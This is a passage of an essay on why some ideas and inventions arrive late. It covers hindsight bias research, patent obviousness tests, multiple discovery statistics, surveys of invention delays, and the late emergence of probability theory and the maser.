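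A Brazilian team, Seda and colleagues (2025), had less success. In *Hindsight Bias*, they tested 431 people and found no significant difference in their main comparison, and an effect of only d = 0.12 when they pooled everything. FORRT lists another failed replication from 2024, but the two may share their data. The 2024 study also looked at depressive symptoms, and its result is worded almost identically.

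The older literature falls between these results. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. They called the effect small and estimated that it might change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on the task.

A bias of this size could not make an unlikely idea look obvious. Suppose a fair judge would give a 5% chance that some Greek would work out natural selection. Doubling the odds raises that to about 9.5%. Multiplying them by 3.5, the largest increase Fischhoff measured, raises it to about 16%, which is still too low to call the idea obvious.

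But his experiments probably understate the problem for ideas. Even the students who did not know what had happened were given a list of four possible outcomes that included the right one. Aristotle had no list of explanations for teeth that included natural selection. For ideas, we need to compare people who know the answer with people who have never seen it.

### Judging an invention after seeing it

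Under American patent law, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious at the time to a person of ordinary skill in the field, so jurors must decide how hard an invention was to think of after they have seen it. In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), the legal scholar Gregory Mandel tested how well they do this by giving mock jurors scenarios about fictitious inventions. He told only some of them what the invention was.

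The patent lawyer Peter Zura summarises the results in *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006). Jurors who did not know the invention were much more likely to say that a solution would not have been obvious. Jurors who knew it and thought it obvious were also more confident in their answers than those who did not know it.

Mandel described the gap as larger than in other legal judgments, such as the one Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) studied in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They asked whether a city should take a precaution against flooding. About 24% of participants who judged beforehand thought it should. Among those who judged after a flood, 57.7% found the city liable for not having done so, according to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*. The people who knew about the flood gave higher marks to the person arguing the city's side, but most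 of them still decided against the city.

Expertise does not seem to help much. Zura reports that judges are as prone to the bias as jurors and patent examiners do only slightly better. A later paper by Mandel, *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016), compared real decisions by courts and the patent office and found "some potential support" for the idea that technical training reduces the bias a little. A modern biologist may therefore be no better than anyone else at judging whether natural selection was easy to think of.

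Part of the gap in Mandel's experiment may be legitimate, however, because jurors who saw the invention learned that a simple device would solve the problem. A simple answer may well be easier to find than a complicated one, but it can still be hard to find if there are thousands of other simple things to try. There were plenty of simple alternatives to natural selection.

In *The Non-Obvious Problem* (2008), Mandel suggests treating different kinds of difficulty separately. Post-it notes were hard to think of but easy to make, whereas anyone can think of an HIV vaccine but nobody knew how to make one. Natural selection was hard in both respects, since Darwin needed twenty years and hundreds of pages to support an idea that takes a minute to explain. The intelligence explosion is easy to describe now, and the only difficulty is finding out whether it will happen.

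Nobody knows yet whether the intelligence explosion hypothesis is right, so Fischhoff's effect, which comes from knowing the outcome, cannot explain why it seems obvious. People who find it obvious know only the idea, like the jurors who had seen the invention. They may overestimate how easily Good's predecessors could have thought of it, and the fact that it seems obvious to them is no evidence that he was right.

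### How patent law dates an idea

Courts have tried to make judgments of obviousness depend less on feeling. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court told judges to establish what people in the field already knew, how the invention differed from it and what level of skill was ordinary before deciding whether the invention was obvious. The Court never said how large the difference must be. Judge Learned Hand had complained that the older standard was "as fugitive, impalpable, wayward, and vague a phantom" as any in the law, and Mandel thinks the newer one is just as vague.

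The Court also allowed evidence from the invention's history. An invention was probably not obvious if people had long needed it and skilled people had tried and failed to produce it, but it probably was obvious if several people reached it independently at about the same time. For some years the federal appeals court for patents went further, requiring some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine known parts before it would call the combination obvious. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the rigid use of that test.

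Mandel found that none of this eliminates hindsight bias in mock jurors. But courts can also overcorrect. Lunney and Johnson (2012) argue in *Not So Obvious After All* that before *KSR* the appeals court treated almost nothing as obvious. A historian too worried about hindsight could make the same mistake and conclude that no late idea could have been found earlier.

These tests are still useful for natural selection because they apply to a particular date and a particular kind of person. In 1800 few people felt a need for a new theory of where species come from, since most naturalists thought they already had one. By 1836 Herschel was calling the replacement of extinct species by new ones the "mystery of mysteries". Lamarck and Chambers had both offered mechanisms by 1844, but neither convinced many naturalists. Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection independently. This history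 suggests that the idea was fairly obvious by the 1850s to a travelling naturalist who already believed in evolution, and to hardly anyone before that.

Other people's failure to find an idea is good evidence that it was hard to find only if they were looking for it. Blyth, who thought species were fixed, was not looking for an explanation of how they change.

### Chosen sentences and lost thoughts

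Someone with no hindsight bias at all could still misjudge how obvious an idea was, because the historical record is a biased sample.

Historians of evolution tend to quote the ancient sentences that resemble Darwin and leave out the rest. Lucretius's poem has about 7,400 lines. Suppose it makes 500 separate claims about nature, and each has a 1% chance of resembling some modern theory by luck. We should then expect about five matches, with a better than 99% chance of at least one. If a historian quotes only those five, Lucretius seems to have anticipated modern science. Such selective quotation makes ancient writers seem closer to modern theories than they were, and the theories seem easier to reach. Historians can correct for this by deciding which passages to examine before checking for matches, and by reporting the misses along with the hits.

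Missing records distort our view in the opposite direction, because they can make an idea look rarer and harder to think of than it was. Epicurus is said to have filled about 300 rolls of papyrus, and nearly all of them are gone. None of Democritus's books survives whole. Farmers and animal breeders, who had the most experience of heredity, mostly wrote nothing. If fifty people in antiquity had thought of natural selection, and each had a 1% chance of leaving a record that survived, there would still be about a 60% chance that we had no trace of any of them.

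Some ideas go unnoticed for years even in print, as Matthew's and Hutton's did. Readers took an interest in their passages only because natural selection had become famous, and people don't usually search old books for forerunners of a theory that failed.

We shouldn't rely too heavily on lost ideas, since people can invent them to support any conclusion. They are also more plausible for the easy part of the theory, selection itself, which any shepherd could have noticed, than for the claim that selection produces new species. The lack of surviving records is therefore weak evidence about how many people noticed selection, but somewhat better evidence about how many used it to explain species.

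### What weakens the bias?

Warning people about hindsight bias barely reduces it. In the flood study, a warning against judging with hindsight reduced the share who found the city liable from 57.7% to 56%. Mandel's mock jurors did no better with warnings based on real jury instructions. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect".

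A more pointed appeal has had mixed results. The second part of Zura's post describes mock trials in which the defence lawyer accused the other side of turning jurors into "Monday morning quarterbacks", an American phrase for people who criticise Sunday's football decisions after they know the score. The accusation significantly reduced hindsight bias in a commercial case, but it failed when jurors had to decide whether an invention was obvious.

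Thinking about how things could have gone differently works better. Slovic and Fischhoff asked participants to explain how an experiment might have produced the opposite result, and this reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In 1988 the psychologist Hal Arkes and his colleagues found a similar improvement among neuropsychologists who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis, including the ones they had been told were wrong. Even after fifty years of research, Fischhoff wrote only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help" in his 2025 review.

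The method at least takes little effort to try. For natural selection, it means building the strongest argument against the theory from what people knew at the time.

### The case against natural selection in 1800

Imagine a well-read naturalist in 1800 who has just finished Hutton's chapter. She accepts that the weakest animals die and that the survivors pass on their qualities. Someone then suggests that this process, given enough time, made every species.

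She might begin with the breeders. Robert Bakewell had transformed Leicestershire sheep in a few decades by carefully choosing which animals to mate, but they were still sheep. People had bred dogs for thousands of years and produced greyhounds, mastiffs and spaniels, all of which could still interbreed. If deliberate selection had never made a new species, she could ask why anyone should expect one from cold winters and foxes, which kill many good animals along with the bad.

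Crosses between species also suggested that species had real boundaries. Mules are almost always sterile. In the 1760s the German botanist Joseph Kölreuter crossed two species of tobacco and got plants that set no seed with their own pollen. When he crossed such hybrids with one of the parent species for several generations, their descendants returned to that parent's form, so the boundary seemed to return even after a successful cross. And the animals Aristotle described were still easy to recognise more than two thousand years later.

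The eye was another difficulty for natural selection. A lens is useless without something behind it to receive the image, so it seemed that a half-finished eye would give its owner no advantage to pass on. Worker bees were even harder to explain. They carry pollen in baskets on their hind legs. The queen has no baskets, and workers normally leave no offspring, so it was hard to see how selection could have produced the baskets.

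Finally, she already had an explanation. An intelligent creator accounted for the eye, the bee and the fixity of species. Cuvier had used mammoths to show that species could go extinct, but nobody had seen a new one appear.

This is a strong case, and accepting it in 1800 would have been reasonable. Its weakest point was geography. Buffon had noticed in the 1760s that the hot regions of Africa and South America have almost entirely different mammals. If a creator had fitted each animal to its climate, similar climates should have similar animals. She could reply that the creator had his reasons, but then her theory would have predicted nothing.

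She could not have answered most of her own objections. To see that a few decades of sheep breeding prove little, she would have needed to believe that nature had millions of years, far more than Buffon's published estimate allowed. To reply convincingly about the eye, she would have needed the series Darwin later assembled of simpler eyes in living animals, each useful to its owner.

The bees are different. Darwin wrote that sterile insects, such as worker bees, at first seemed "actually fatal" to his whole theory. He answered that selection can act on families, and he illustrated this with cattle. An ox is castrated and has no calves, but a farmer who wants oxen with long horns can keep breeding from the bulls and cows that produce them. Cattle breeders already knew this in 1800.

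## Do inventions and discoveries usually arrive soon after they become possible?

Muehlhauser chose natural selection and the intelligence explosion because they looked late, so they can't show how common late ideas are. To find that out, sociologists, historians and economists have collected many examples of discoveries and inventions. If most of them appeared within a few decades of becoming possible, a delay of two thousand years would be exceptional, and anyone claiming to have found one would need strong evidence.

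### Multiple discovery

People often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Two astronomers independently predicted Neptune, for example, and two experimenters liquefied oxygen within about a month of each other. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks, according to *Progression of the Inevitable* by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their conclusion that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

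The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing in a 1961 paper that even discoveries with one known finder are potential multiples, because other scientists on the same track stop when they read that somebody has got there first. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he called multiples "extraordinarily frequent and typical" and pointed out that people had repeatedly rediscovered this idea for at least a century and a half.

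Critics object that many of these discoveries were not really the same. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen people who had contributed to the law of conservation of energy in the 1830s and 1840s. He found that they had often said quite different things, and thought they had found various pieces of the law that others soon put together. The objection also applies to inventions. Carl Gustaf de Laval built a steam turbine in 1882 and Charles Parsons built one in 1884, but they were different kinds of turbine. Even when scientists treat modern papers as reporting the same discovery, some of these "twins" are more alike than others, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

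Almost any discovery can be described loosely enough to count as a multiple. But this objection is weaker against the idea that timing matters. If a dozen people find related pieces of a theory within twenty years, something has probably made those pieces easier to find, even if no two people found the same one.

More seriously, Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that Ogburn and Thomas did not try to count the discoveries that only one person made. Their list of 148 cases therefore cannot show what share of all discoveries were made independently by more than one person. Merton also admitted that historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others tried and failed.

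### How many ideas does nobody find?

In 1963 the historian of science Derek Price used a simple model to explain multiples by chance. He imagined a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples attract several hands and others attract none. If the average number of finders per idea is m, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that exactly k people find a particular idea:

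P(k) = m^k · e^(−m) / k!

Price set m to 1 and compared the result with 261 multiples from a collection by Merton and Elinor Barber.

| Number of finders | Model, per 1,000 ideas | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 8 |

In this model, multiples can be frequent even when many ideas are missed. People find 26% of the ideas more than once but miss 37% altogether. The psychologist Dean Simonton later collected 579 multiples and estimated an average of about 0.8 finders per idea, which would leave 45% of ideas unfound.

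Kelly (2010) uses Simonton's work to support a different conclusion, that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. In Price's model, a second run would produce a partly different set, because different discoveries would go unmade.

People probably miss more than a few ideas, because the average number of finders per idea doesn't seem to be much higher than 1. In Merton and Barber's collection, 69% of multiple discoveries have exactly two finders, but only 9% would if the average were 5.

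However, Price had to infer the 37% from the shape of the rest of the distribution, because the collection contains no ideas with zero finders. Other assumptions give almost the same shape. Suppose that somebody eventually finds every idea, and that on average 0.7 more people find it before hearing of the discovery. Then 69% of multiples have two finders, 24% have three and 6% have four, compared with 70%, 23% and 6% in Price's model. A collection of this size is too small to distinguish the two models, even though people miss more than a third of all ideas in Price's and none in the other.

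The true number of unfound ideas could also be much higher than Price's estimate. If we added 5,000 obscure ideas with an average of 0.01 finders each to his 1,000, they would probably not add a single multiple to the list, but about 4,950 of them would remain unfound. Simonton ran six simulations with different assumptions about how scientists communicate and how hard ideas are to find. All six gave the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of unfound ideas.

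The model does show that a very late idea can't be a typical one. If ideas have an average of one finder per period, 37% are still undiscovered after one period, 14% after two and less than 1% after five. If a period lasts fifty years, two thousand years is forty periods, and the chance that a typical idea stays undiscovered that long is about 4 in a billion billion. So anyone who believes the Greeks could have discovered natural selection must also believe that it was far harder to find than the average discovery, or that ancient thinkers made discoveries much more slowly.

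### Measured rates

Researchers have since tried to count discoveries made only once as well as multiples. Clancy, an economist, reviews several attempts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said it had happened with their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was roughly 2.5%.

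The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure in structural biology, which works out the shapes of proteins. For 2.9% of proteins, two teams had been working on the same one without knowing it. Hill and Stein could see this because biologists deposit each finished structure in a database before they publish. The rate looks far lower among American patents. The patent office issued 1,329 decisions on rival claims to the same invention between 1998 and 2014, and Clancy estimates that this is about 0.02% of successful applications.

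Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, got a very different result in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* He took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and checked whether others had worked independently on the same invention. He found some kind of parallel effort for 105 of them. For 72, or 38% of the full list, at least two efforts succeeded or nearly did.

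Potter counted a description of a device if it included a mechanism that might plausibly have worked, even if nobody could yet build it. In 1926, for example, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on something like a transistor, two decades before Bell Labs made one, although the materials of the time were almost certainly not good enough. But Potter tried to exclude copies. Thomas Hancock developed his process for hardening rubber after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber, so their work did not count as independent.

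The most likely reason for the gap between 3% and 38% is that the inventions on Potter's list are more important. All of them are famous, and they often solved problems that many people were working on. Hardly anyone competes to find the structure of an obscure protein. Historians also search harder for the rivals of famous inventors, so better records may explain part of the gap.

Clancy uses the lower rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 0.97^20, or 54%. At 2% a year, it is 67%. These figures assume that the chance stays constant and that all ideas are alike, and Clancy doubts both assumptions. They suggest that an ordinary idea can easily go unpublished for decades, even among modern scientists, though if everyone knows an idea to be valuable,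 somebody else will probably find it before long.

### When does an invention become possible?

A more direct way to measure lateness is to compare when people first made something with when they first could have. An invention usually has several prerequisites and becomes possible only when the last of them is available. If an engine needs a metal from 1700, a tool from 1780 and a fuel from 1850, its earliest possible date is 1850.

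Overlooking a prerequisite can therefore make an invention seem possible earlier than it was, but not later, so a careless analysis will tend to exaggerate the delay. A historian who overlooks the fuel will think the engine was possible by 1780 and came seventy years late. An article in Asterisk magazine notes that glassblowing began about two thousand years ago, but that the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. That looks like a delay of more than a thousand years, but this conclusion assumes that an hourglass needs only blown glass and sand.

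Jason Crawford is the founder of the Roots of Progress, an organisation that studies the history of technology. In his essay *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, he argues that anyone who claims an invention could have come much earlier must examine every part, material and manufacturing process. He learned this from one of his own examples, the first ancestor of the bicycle, which dates from the 1810s. It had a wooden frame and iron tyres, both ancient technologies, but a reader told him that it reportedly also had brass ball bearings, which were much newer and may have been essential for reducing friction.

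#### Hero's steam engine

In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described the aeolipile, a hollow ball that spins when steam escapes from two bent pipes on its sides. The device fails Crawford's test, so it does not show that the Romans could have had an industrial revolution, though people often cite it as proof. It was a small turbine that produced very little torque, or turning force. By one estimate, James Watt's eighteenth-century engine produced 250,000 times more. Watt's engine also used steam to move a piston, so slightly improving the aeolipile would not have led to it.

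Crawford had suspected this before he found the estimate. In the early eighteenth century, Thomas Newcomen built a piston engine so large it needed its own building. He and his successors were capable and worked hard on the problem. If a spinning ball on a table could have done the job, one of them would probably have used it.

Steam turbines began to drive heavy machinery only after Parsons built his in 1884. People had known the general idea for about eighteen centuries by then, but that had not been enough to make a useful turbine.

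#### The electronic computer

Crawford's best example for the opposite claim, that an invention could not have come earlier, is the computer. Before ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1945, engineers had built working machines with electromechanical switches. Governments at war badly wanted faster calculation. ENIAC used vacuum tubes instead, and it multiplied more than 2,000 times as fast as one of the best earlier machines. Crawford concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the invention of the amplifying vacuum tube in 1907. The case is strong because people had a motive, had already tried without vacuum tubes, and did far better with them.

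Crawford uses the word "practical" strictly. He counts a machine as an invention only once it is good enough for people to want to use it. By that standard, Babbage had the idea of a computer but did not invent it.

#### The Wright Flyer

The aeroplane shows how to apply the test. To fly level, an aeroplane needs enough thrust to overcome drag. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 weighed about 340 kilograms with a pilot, a force of roughly 3,300 newtons, and its wings produced about six times as much lift as drag. The drag was therefore about 550 newtons. At 13 metres per second, overcoming it takes

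550 × 13 ≈ 7,200 watts

The propellers and chains wasted about a quarter of the engine's power, so the engine had to supply roughly 9,500 watts, or 13 horsepower. The Wright brothers' engine supplied about 12 horsepower and weighed around 80 kilograms. A Watt steam engine of the same power weighed several tonnes.

Tabarrok writes on Marginal Revolution that engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight. On this estimate, the Wrights were only about fifteen years late. Most of the other parts, such as wood, cloth and wire, were older. The chain drive came from bicycles, which took their modern form in 1885.

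The aeroplane needed more than a light engine. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had one that gave about 52 horsepower, and his aeroplane still fell into the Potomac twice in the last months of 1903. The Wrights had spent three years learning to control gliders and testing wings in a wind tunnel. That work did not require an engine, so although the aeroplane itself had to wait for one, someone could in principle have gained this knowledge much earlier.

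### Potter's survey of 190 inventions

Checking one invention this carefully takes a lot of work. In May 2026 Potter published a much larger survey in Construction Physics, again covering 190 inventions. He asked Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's language model, how early people could have built a working example of each one. For 166 of them, the model gave an earliest plausible date and a later date by which building the invention would have been straightforward.

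The earliest plausible date was within fifty years of the real one for 64% of the inventions, and the straightforward date was within fifty years for 90%. Thirty inventions, or 18% of those with dates, came more than a hundred years after they first became plausible, and eight, or 5%, came more than a thousand years after. The gaps became shorter after 1900. Tabarrok lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete among the most overdue inventions, with the Jacquard loom and canning less overdue.

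An exceptional builder could have made about a quarter of the inventions (the difference between 90% and 64%) more than fifty years earlier, when making them was not yet straightforward. Whether those inventions were late depends on how much skill and luck one expects of the builder. The missing dates matter less, because even if all 24 undated inventions had come more than fifty years late, the share within fifty years would still be about 56%.

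Potter put the full prompt and the model's answer for each invention on GitHub, so other people can check the model's reasoning. His earlier count of rivals offers some independent support, because he made it without asking a model for dates. If most inventions had been possible for centuries, we wouldn't expect more than half of a similar list to have parallel efforts, often within a few years of each other. But both surveys consist mostly of famous inventions, so they could share some errors.

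The model already had information about how each invention works, so hindsight may have biased its dates. It may also have missed a hidden prerequisite, as Crawford did with the ball bearings. Either problem would make an invention seem to have arrived later than it could have. But histories of technology often explain why an invention came when it did, and a model that repeats those explanations may treat a convenient part as a necessary one, which would make the invention look less late. *Asterisk* traces the movie camera back to Colt's revolver, by way of an astronomer who borrowed its turning mechanism to photograph Venus. The revolver inspired the camera, but a camera might have been possible without it.

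The list contains only inventions that somebody eventually made. An invention that has been possible since 1700 but is still unthought of would have a gap of more than three hundred years, and it can't appear on the list. The share of long delays among all possible inventions could therefore be higher than 18%, and no survey of this kind can measure how much higher.

A "working example" is also a lower standard than Crawford's, because first versions often barely work. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* mentions that the first steamship across the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and that the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed completely after three weeks. If people could have built a feeble version of something in 1700 but a useful one only in 1850, they may have had little reason to build it before 1850. Even the date when something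 was actually invented often depends on which version counts. *Asterisk* gives three possible dates for the light-emitting diode: a working version in 1927, a reinvention in 1962 and the first practical display in 1968.

The shorter gaps after 1900 also have a partly mechanical explanation. An invention can't be delayed for longer than its newest prerequisite has existed. ENIAC needed vacuum tubes, so it could have been at most 38 years late. Inventions that depend on electronics or synthetic chemicals have had little time to be late, however slow their inventors were. An idea can be centuries late only if all its prerequisites are centuries old, so a search for such ideas can skip any that need a recent prerequisite.

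### Waiting for somebody to think of it

Crawford (2022) adds two factors to explain how long inventions take to arrive once they are possible. First, an invention must have a market, meaning that people will buy it at a price the maker can accept. Second, even with a market, the wait is unpredictable, because someone has to have the idea, find the time and money, and keep going when the first attempts fail.

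The length of this wait depends heavily on how many people might have the idea. Suppose that each of N possible finders has a small chance p of finding it in any year. The chance that somebody finds it that year is close to N × p, and the expected wait is

1 / (N × p) years

Suppose each person who could find an idea has a 1 in 10 million chance of finding it in any year. With 10,000 such people, the expected wait is 1,000 years. With a million, it is ten years, although the idea is equally hard for each person in both cases.

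The wait also varies widely around its average. With 10,000 finders, there is about a 10% chance that somebody has the idea within the first century and a 14% chance that nobody has had it after two thousand years. Two equally difficult ideas could easily arrive a thousand years apart by chance, and historians might look for a special obstacle that held back the second one when there was none.

Only some people are in a position to make a given invention or discovery. The flying shuttle required someone who knew how a loom works and had a reason to change it. Natural selection required someone who knew about heredity, wondered where species come from and had time to think about it. The ancient world may have had fewer than 10,000 people like that at any moment.

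The same arithmetic helps explain multiples. Suppose news of a discovery takes two years to reach everyone. The chance that somebody else makes the discovery in those two years is about 18% with a million finders and 0.2% with 10,000. Large research communities should therefore have short waits and many multiples. But Potter found no clear change in the rate of multiples between 1800 and 1970, although the number of scientists and engineers grew enormously. Faster communication may have cancelled out the growth, since people who hear of a discovery sooner have less time to duplicate it. Or the remaining inventions may have become harder to find.

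Crawford thinks many famous delays are normal. He is not surprised by a gap of two or three decades between a scientific discovery and an invention based on it, or by the half-century between Newcomen's engine and Watt's. He finds the late arrival of the flying shuttle and the cotton gin more surprising than that of wheeled suitcases, because the first two had an obvious use in a large industry, whereas wheeled suitcases are only convenient.

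He writes that he can't immediately think of a gap his model fails to explain. This is weak evidence for the model, because a random wait of unknown average length can explain almost any gap. The model becomes testable only if someone estimates N and p before looking at the delay. Crawford had similarly suggested that an economist fit such a model to data and identify the inventions that took longer than it predicts.

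### Do theories behave like inventions?

Developing a theory doesn't require materials like steel or glass, so we might expect theories to arrive even sooner after they become possible than inventions do. Mathematics is the best place to check this, because mathematicians need little more than paper. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) collects many examples of simultaneous discovery. One is Cook's theorem, a founding result in the study of which problems are hard for computers. Stephen Cook published it in North America in 1971, and Leonid Levin published much the same result in the Soviet Union in 1973.

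Neither man could have stated the theorem much earlier, because it depends on Turing's 1936 definition of computation and on work from the 1960s about which problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. A theory's conceptual prerequisites can therefore be as recent as any invention's. Another of Whitty's examples, Kuratowski's theorem, identifies the networks that cannot be drawn on paper without lines crossing. Several mathematicians reached it within a few years of 1930.

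But mathematicians have also long missed results that colleagues elsewhere already had. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians read relatively little of each other's work. Clancy quotes Persi Diaconis of Harvard, who had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. American mathematicians were numerous and well trained, and the solution needed no equipment that they lacked. It isn't clear how much mathematics as a whole lost from the separation, since American research did not obviously improve much once the Soviet results arrived.

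Conceptual prerequisites are also harder to date than physical ones, which can leave objects to examine, such as a piece of blown glass or an old engine. It is hard to say when people could first think of the mind as a machine that follows instructions, or of a species as a population of differing individuals. A historian who doesn't notice that such a concept was once new will leave it off the list of prerequisites, and the theory that depended on it will look more overdue than it was.

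Crawford's second condition, a market, has no close equivalent for most theories. A weaver who made a faster loom could sell more cloth, but Matthew gained nothing from his account of new species. Inventors also learn quickly whether they are right because they can try the machine, while a theorist may have to wait decades for a test. Merton noted that published findings have often gone unnoticed until somebody else rediscovered them. N × p may therefore be much lower for a theory than for a profitable machine with equally old prerequisites.

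The figures for inventions are therefore more useful for the intelligence explosion than for natural selection. The twenty-two years from Turing's 1936 paper to Good's lecture would be an ordinary delay by Crawford's standard. For natural selection, the answer depends on whether the fossils and island species that persuaded Darwin were needed to think of the idea or only to argue well for it. If they were needed to think of it, Matthew was only a few decades late in 1831. Otherwise, the theory belongs with the 5% of Potter's inventions that came more than a thousand years after they became possible.

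## Why do some ideas wait for centuries?

Potter estimates that about one in twenty famous inventions came more than a thousand years after it first became plausible. People at the time could have noticed some of the causes of such delays, but others became visible only once the idea existed, so a forecaster needs to know why an idea was late as well as how late it was.

### Dice without a theory of chance

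People have gambled for thousands of years, but probability theory dates from 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat wrote to each other about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. The Greeks and Romans threw dice and knucklebones, the ankle bones of sheep or goats, which can land on any of four sides. They understood that long runs of luck are unlikely. Norton (2022), in *Lotteries, bookmaking and ancient randomizers*, quotes Aristotle's remark that throwing a one once or twice is fairly easy, while throwing ten thousand ones would be impossible. But Norton found no ancient theory of the chances of particular throws.

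Any Greek mathematician could have done the arithmetic. Two dice can fall in 36 ways. Six of these add up to seven and only one adds up to twelve, so in 300 throws a player should see about 50 sevens and 8 twelves.

In *The Emergence of Probability* (2006, first published in 1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking rejected several common explanations for why the idea of probability came so late, including piety, clumsy numerals and the belief that everything happens by necessity. He thought people lacked the concept. Probability now covers both how often something happens and how strongly the evidence supports a belief. In the Middle Ages, a "probable" opinion was one that respected authorities approved. Renaissance scholars treated natural signs as a kind of testimony, and trusted a sign more if it had often been right. In Hacking's account, this habit linked frequency to belief, and the modern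 concept appeared around 1660. According to Shells and Pebbles' *On Hacking's Emergence of Probability* (2016), he turned to history because he was dissatisfied with other writers' failure to separate the two meanings.

In *The Science of Conjecture* (2001), the mathematician James Franklin objected that people had reasoned carefully about uncertain evidence long before 1660. Medieval lawyers could count a single good witness as half a proof, and merchants paid to insure their ships. Franklin also thought counting the possible cases was much harder than it looks today.

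A problem with three dice shows why some ideas wait for centuries. A total of 10 is slightly more likely than a total of 9, though they seem equally likely because each can come from six sets of numbers. The difference arises because some sets can fall in more orders than others. For example, 4, 3 and 2 can fall in six orders, while 3, 3 and 3 can fall in only one. Counting every order gives 25 ways to make 9 and 27 ways to make 10, out of 216. A player would need roughly 11,000 throws of accurately made dice to detect this difference by experience.

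But there were obstacles besides counting. The thirteenth-century Latin poem *De Vetula* contains the correct method, but Norton points out that hundreds of years passed before anyone developed the theory.

Norton's explanation is that gamblers did not need a theory of probability. If everyone throws the same bones under the same rules, the game is fair however unevenly the bones fall. Dice from the Netherlands fit this account. Nearly 90% of the dice made before about AD 650 are noticeably lopsided, compared with fewer than 40% of those made after 1450, which suggests that players had begun to care about the chance of each face. Better tools may explain part of the change. Norton also thinks Hacking's account requires too much, since someone could have worked out how dice behave without any theory of belief.

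Fair rules can't fully explain the delay, however. A player who knew that seven comes up six times as often as twelve could have made a lot of money from side bets, so some gamblers had a motive to work out the odds. Probability mainly fails the premises check, because few people seem to have thought they could work out how often something would happen by counting the possible cases. A Roman could hardly have identified that idea as missing, but he could have noticed that people bet every evening on events whose frequencies nobody had recorded.

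Norton goes further and says the better question is why anyone found probability theory at all, because it is surprising that the same rules cover knucklebones, dice and lots drawn from an urn. If he is right, the theory was less overdue than one might think from its simple arithmetic.

### The maser

The maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser, combined ideas that physicists and engineers had known separately for decades. The physicists' part was stimulated emission, described by Einstein in 1917, in which an excited atom that meets radiation of the right wavelength gives off more of the same radiation. Experiments confirmed the effect in the 1920s, but it seemed only of academic interest, according to a history published by the optics society Optica.

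Stimulated emission doesn't normally amplify anything, because unexcited molecules absorb the radiation again. In a gas at a steady temperature, the ratio of excited to unexcited molecules is roughly

N₂/N₁ = e^(−E/kT)

where E is the energy difference between the two states, T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. For microwaves of 1.25 centimetres at room temperature, the ratio is about 0.996. For every 1,000 molecules that can absorb there are only 996 that can emit, so the gas weakens the beam. An amplifier needs more molecules in the excited state than in the lower one.

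Even then, each pass through the gas strengthens the wave only slightly. But if the gain is 1% per pass, a thousand passes multiply the wave by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Radio engineers had been feeding a signal back into its own amplifier since the 1910s, but physicists may not have thought in these terms. Siegman (2006), in *Einstein, masers, and lasers*, asked whether Einstein would have come across an amplifier of any kind in 1916.

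The historian Joan Bromberg explains in Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* (1992) how wartime radar brought these ideas together. Physicists working on radar had to learn electrical engineering. They also found that radar with a wavelength of 1.25 centimetres reached only about 15 miles, instead of the usual 75 to 100, apparently because water vapour absorbed the waves. After the war they bought surplus radar parts cheaply and used them to study how molecules absorb microwaves. Only one paper in the field is known from before the war, but by 1948 there were at least a hundred.

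Charles Townes had designed radar bombing systems before he became a physics professor at Columbia University. On 26 April 1951 he was sitting on a park bench in Washington before a meeting about how to generate shorter waves. He knew that two Harvard physicists had recently put more than half of a set of particles into the excited state, and his radar work had taught him about feedback. He realised that a metal cavity of the right size would send the waves back through the excited molecules repeatedly. His student James Gordon had a working maser by April 1954.

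Joseph Weber, a former Navy engineer, had the idea of amplifying microwaves this way while taking a physics course in 1948–49, according to the American Institute of Physics. He had the right training in both fields but missed the step that made the device useful, which was trapping the waves in a cavity. He saw no need for it because he wanted to amplify waves, not generate them. He calculated that the effect would be tiny and gave up.

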